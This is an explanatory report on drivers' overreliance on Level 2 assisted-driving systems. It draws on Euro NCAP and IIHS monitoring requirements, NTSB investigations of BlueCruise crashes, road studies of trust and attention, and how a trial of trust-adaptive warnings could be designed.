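Euro NCAP awards driver-monitoring points to a car with assisted driving only if the car also scores at least 50% in separate assessments of how it shares the driving and how it monitors the driver. The condition is meant to prevent overreliance. Drivers cannot adjust how sensitive the monitoring is, but if the car can intervene as well as warn, the carmaker may let them silence further distraction warnings for the rest of the trip by acknowledging the first one. This option reduces annoyance, but drivers who overtrust the car may be the most likely to use it. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) also includes an on-road evaluation of each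 car, and a feature can lose its score if drivers have serious problems accepting it, for example because it annoys them.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. When IIHS announced the programme, Automotive Fleet reported that a good rating would require a system to ensure that drivers look at the road and keep their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. The system would also need escalating alerts and an emergency procedure. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), none of the first 14 systems was rated good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor.

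Regulators are also considering rules that would relax the requirement for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal that covers periods when the car gives no prompt to hold the wheel, manoeuvres that the car starts by itself away from motorways, and stronger monitoring of disengagement. GlobalAutoRegs also records that, in discussions of related amendments, Norway's representative welcomed better monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Drivers who neither steer nor start lane changes have fewer reminders that they are still responsible for the driving.

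### How investigators diagnosed overreliance

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 120 km/h on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away before the crash.

The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After these glances, he looked at the road for only 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash about longer looks away. In the final five seconds it classified him as attentive, because a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to reset the five-second timer.

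NTSB investigators concluded from the driver's glances and his failure to react that he was distracted and relied too much on the automation. They reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. Police had seen no signs that he was intoxicated, and investigators found no mechanical defect or evidence of fatigue. He had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and seemed to understand BlueCruise. The road was lit, he could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds, and another driver had steered around it shortly before.

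Overreliance describes the driver's behavior rather than his beliefs. Nobody measured his trust before the crash, and the agency's investigators did not interview him. People also look at navigation screens when they drive without automation, so the crash data cannot show how much of his inattention came from trusting the car.

He may also not have known that above 65 mph (105 km/h), the car's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles unless its sensors have already detected them moving. Ford chose this design to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this limitation. A separate emergency brake could respond to stationary vehicles, but Ford said it would not expect systems of this kind to do so reliably at night and at such speeds. A driver who had followed moving traffic for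 thousands of miles would have had little reason to discover that the cruise control treated stationary vehicles differently.

In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone. An image from the car's camera showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position with another driver and found that the system classified a driver looking at a phone there as looking through the windscreen. She was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and BlueCruise did not tighten its alerts or speed settings for roadworks.

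NTSB recommended that Ford change its driver monitoring in new cars to:

- warn drivers about short glances away that accumulate over a longer period;
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it;
- time its alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road for as little time as possible.

It also recommended that BlueCruise operate only with automatic emergency braking on, and that its speed settings account for traffic and road complexity. These changes would adapt the car to attention and road conditions without estimating the driver's trust. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Shepardson.

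Counting accumulated glances might have helped in San Antonio, but perhaps only after the second alert. Each alert followed at least five seconds of looking away, so under Euro NCAP's definition the driver would have reached 10 seconds by the second alert, unless he had looked at the road long enough in between to reset the count. The car warned him at that moment anyway. After that, 0.4-second glances at the road would not have reset the count, so the car could have kept warning him. He might still have gone back to the screen, as he did after the first two alerts.

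### Trust after a first drive

Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, studied 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, and also rode as a passenger. The cars were Teslas, Mercedes and Volvos. Before and after the session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations without their help. The table gives five of the situations in which trust changed significantly.

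| Situation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following ordinary motorway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 |
| Motorway curve | 3.63 | 2.81 |
| Motorway at night | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 |
| Deer crossing the road | 2.69 | 2.20 |

Drivers' trust rose for motorway following, which the cars handled well, and fell for curves, where the cars sometimes drifted out of the lane. This suggests that their trust had come to vary more closely with the cars' capability, a property Lee and See call resolution. A single average of trust would not have shown this change.

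Direct experience cannot explain all the changes. Participants' trust in the car fell for night driving and for encounters with deer, although they experienced neither during the drive. An expert in the front passenger seat explained the car's functions, and these comments may have lowered their trust, or participants may have generalised from seeing the car struggle in curves. A group that heard the explanations without driving would help separate these causes. Another sixty people did not complete all three questionnaires, the last of which came two weeks after the drive, and their trust may have changed differently.

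Trust in the car's ability to handle roadworks did not change significantly, so the drive gives little reason to expect that a short introduction would correct the film-watching driver's overtrust.

### Attention after several weeks

A first drive cannot show how people behave once the car becomes familiar. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave people with no experience of advanced driver assistance a Level 2 car for their regular commute and filmed them for six to eight weeks. Before and after this period, participants drove on two stretches of motorway with a researcher in the car, with the automation on and with it off.

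At first, behavioural measures suggested that drivers paid more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving by hand. After several weeks, attention under automation had fallen significantly on the easier stretch of road. Brain recordings did not show a matching fall in attention or workload. The two measures may capture different things, so a designer could get different results depending on which one triggers the adaptation.

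During their commutes, participants used the automation more than 70% of the time, but were less likely to use it when driving was more demanding. They received more system warnings as they gained experience, which Strayer and colleagues interpret as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. They also became more comfortable letting their minds wander, but said they kept watching the system in case they had to take over.

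Side activities also became more common over the weeks, by a similar amount in automated and manual driving. Strayer and colleagues therefore conclude that overreliance on the automation may not have been the direct cause. People may have become more comfortable with the car itself, or with the cameras. Without the recordings of manual driving, the increase could easily have been mistaken for growing overtrust.

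NTSB cites several other road studies in which drivers used phones and in-car screens more, or looked away from the road for longer, when Level 2 automation was on than when they drove manually. In one study it cites, drivers did considerably more side activities with a carmaker's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. This fits UNECE's concern that drivers supervise better systems less, but it does not show whether drivers trusted the later system more or just had more opportunity to do other things.

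### How drivers respond to reminders

Drivers who obey a reminder may not stay more attentive for long. In a 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues, which the NTSB also cites, drivers using systems that required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. At 60 mph, that is about once every three minutes.

Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the Ford twice reminded its driver to hold the wheel when it left hands-free mode, and both times it detected his hands within two seconds. His quick responses suggest that he noticed the reminders, but they did not predict how closely he would watch the road later.

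Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the automation had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, but the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. A driver can learn to satisfy the monitor with an occasional touch, just as the San Antonio driver's short glances satisfied the camera. A trust estimator that used the same signals could misclassify a driver who had learned to avoid warnings as one who was carefully supervising the car.

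Surveys can reveal overtrust more directly by asking drivers what they believe. In a 2024 survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, the share comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer. None of these cars could safely drive without supervision, so that comfort was misplaced. The survey cannot show whether the systems, the advertising or differences between buyers caused the gap.

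### Crashes and insurance claims

If Level 2 automation made driving much safer or more dangerous, the effect should eventually appear in crash rates. IIHS reports that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation showed no statistically significant reduction in insurance claims beyond that associated with other driver assistance. The data came from insurers covering 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, but did not include whether the automation was in use or what kind of road the car was on.

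That could hide a real benefit. If 10% of claims came from motorway crashes in which the automation could have been on, and it prevented a fifth of those crashes, total claims would fall by only 2%. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore also compared police-reported crash rates for the same makes. According to NTSB's summary of the 2024 study, cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, after adjustment for factors such as headlights and visibility. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems with stricter driver monitoring.

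Lists of crashes are even harder to interpret. US carmakers must report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while most other carmakers reported fewer than 32 each. Tesla learns of most incidents from data that its cars transmit. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The difference in counts therefore partly reflects how carmakers find out about crashes. The counts also don't include miles driven with the automation on, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate from them alone.

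Even with those miles, comparing automated with manual driving could mislead. In Strayer and colleagues' study, people used the automation less when driving was demanding. If other drivers do the same, automated miles will be easier on average, and automated driving could have a lower crash rate even if the automation prevents no crashes.

### Testing adaptation to trust on the road

These field studies can show that drivers look away, misunderstand their cars or respond to warnings only briefly. None compares a car that adapts to the driver's trust with an otherwise identical car that does not, so they cannot show what effect adapting would have. If crashes fell by 20% after a carmaker introduced trust-based warnings in a new model, the cause could be better brakes, more cautious buyers or easier roads.

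A carmaker could avoid this problem by taking a group of identical cars and randomly assigning half to get the new software and half to keep ordinary gaze warnings. But crashes are rare, so the groups would have to be very large. If one car in 1,000 had a relevant crash each year and the new software prevented a fifth of those crashes, a one-year trial would need about 350,000 cars in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

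Long glances away from the road are far more common than crashes, so a trial that measured them could be much smaller. But drivers might learn to satisfy the new system with quick glances at the road, so researchers would also need an independent measure, such as how early drivers start slowing for roadworks.

Investigators would need better crash records. The San Antonio car's driver-monitoring module kept data from only the last five seconds before impact, and a second module, which should have recorded what the car detected ahead, stored nothing about the crash. The NTSB has recommended that US regulators require new Level 2 cars to record driver alerts and system faults. A trust-adaptive car would also have to record its estimate of the driver's trust and every change it made in response. Otherwise, investigators could not tell whether the car had misjudged the driver's trust or had judged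 it correctly but the driver had not responded.
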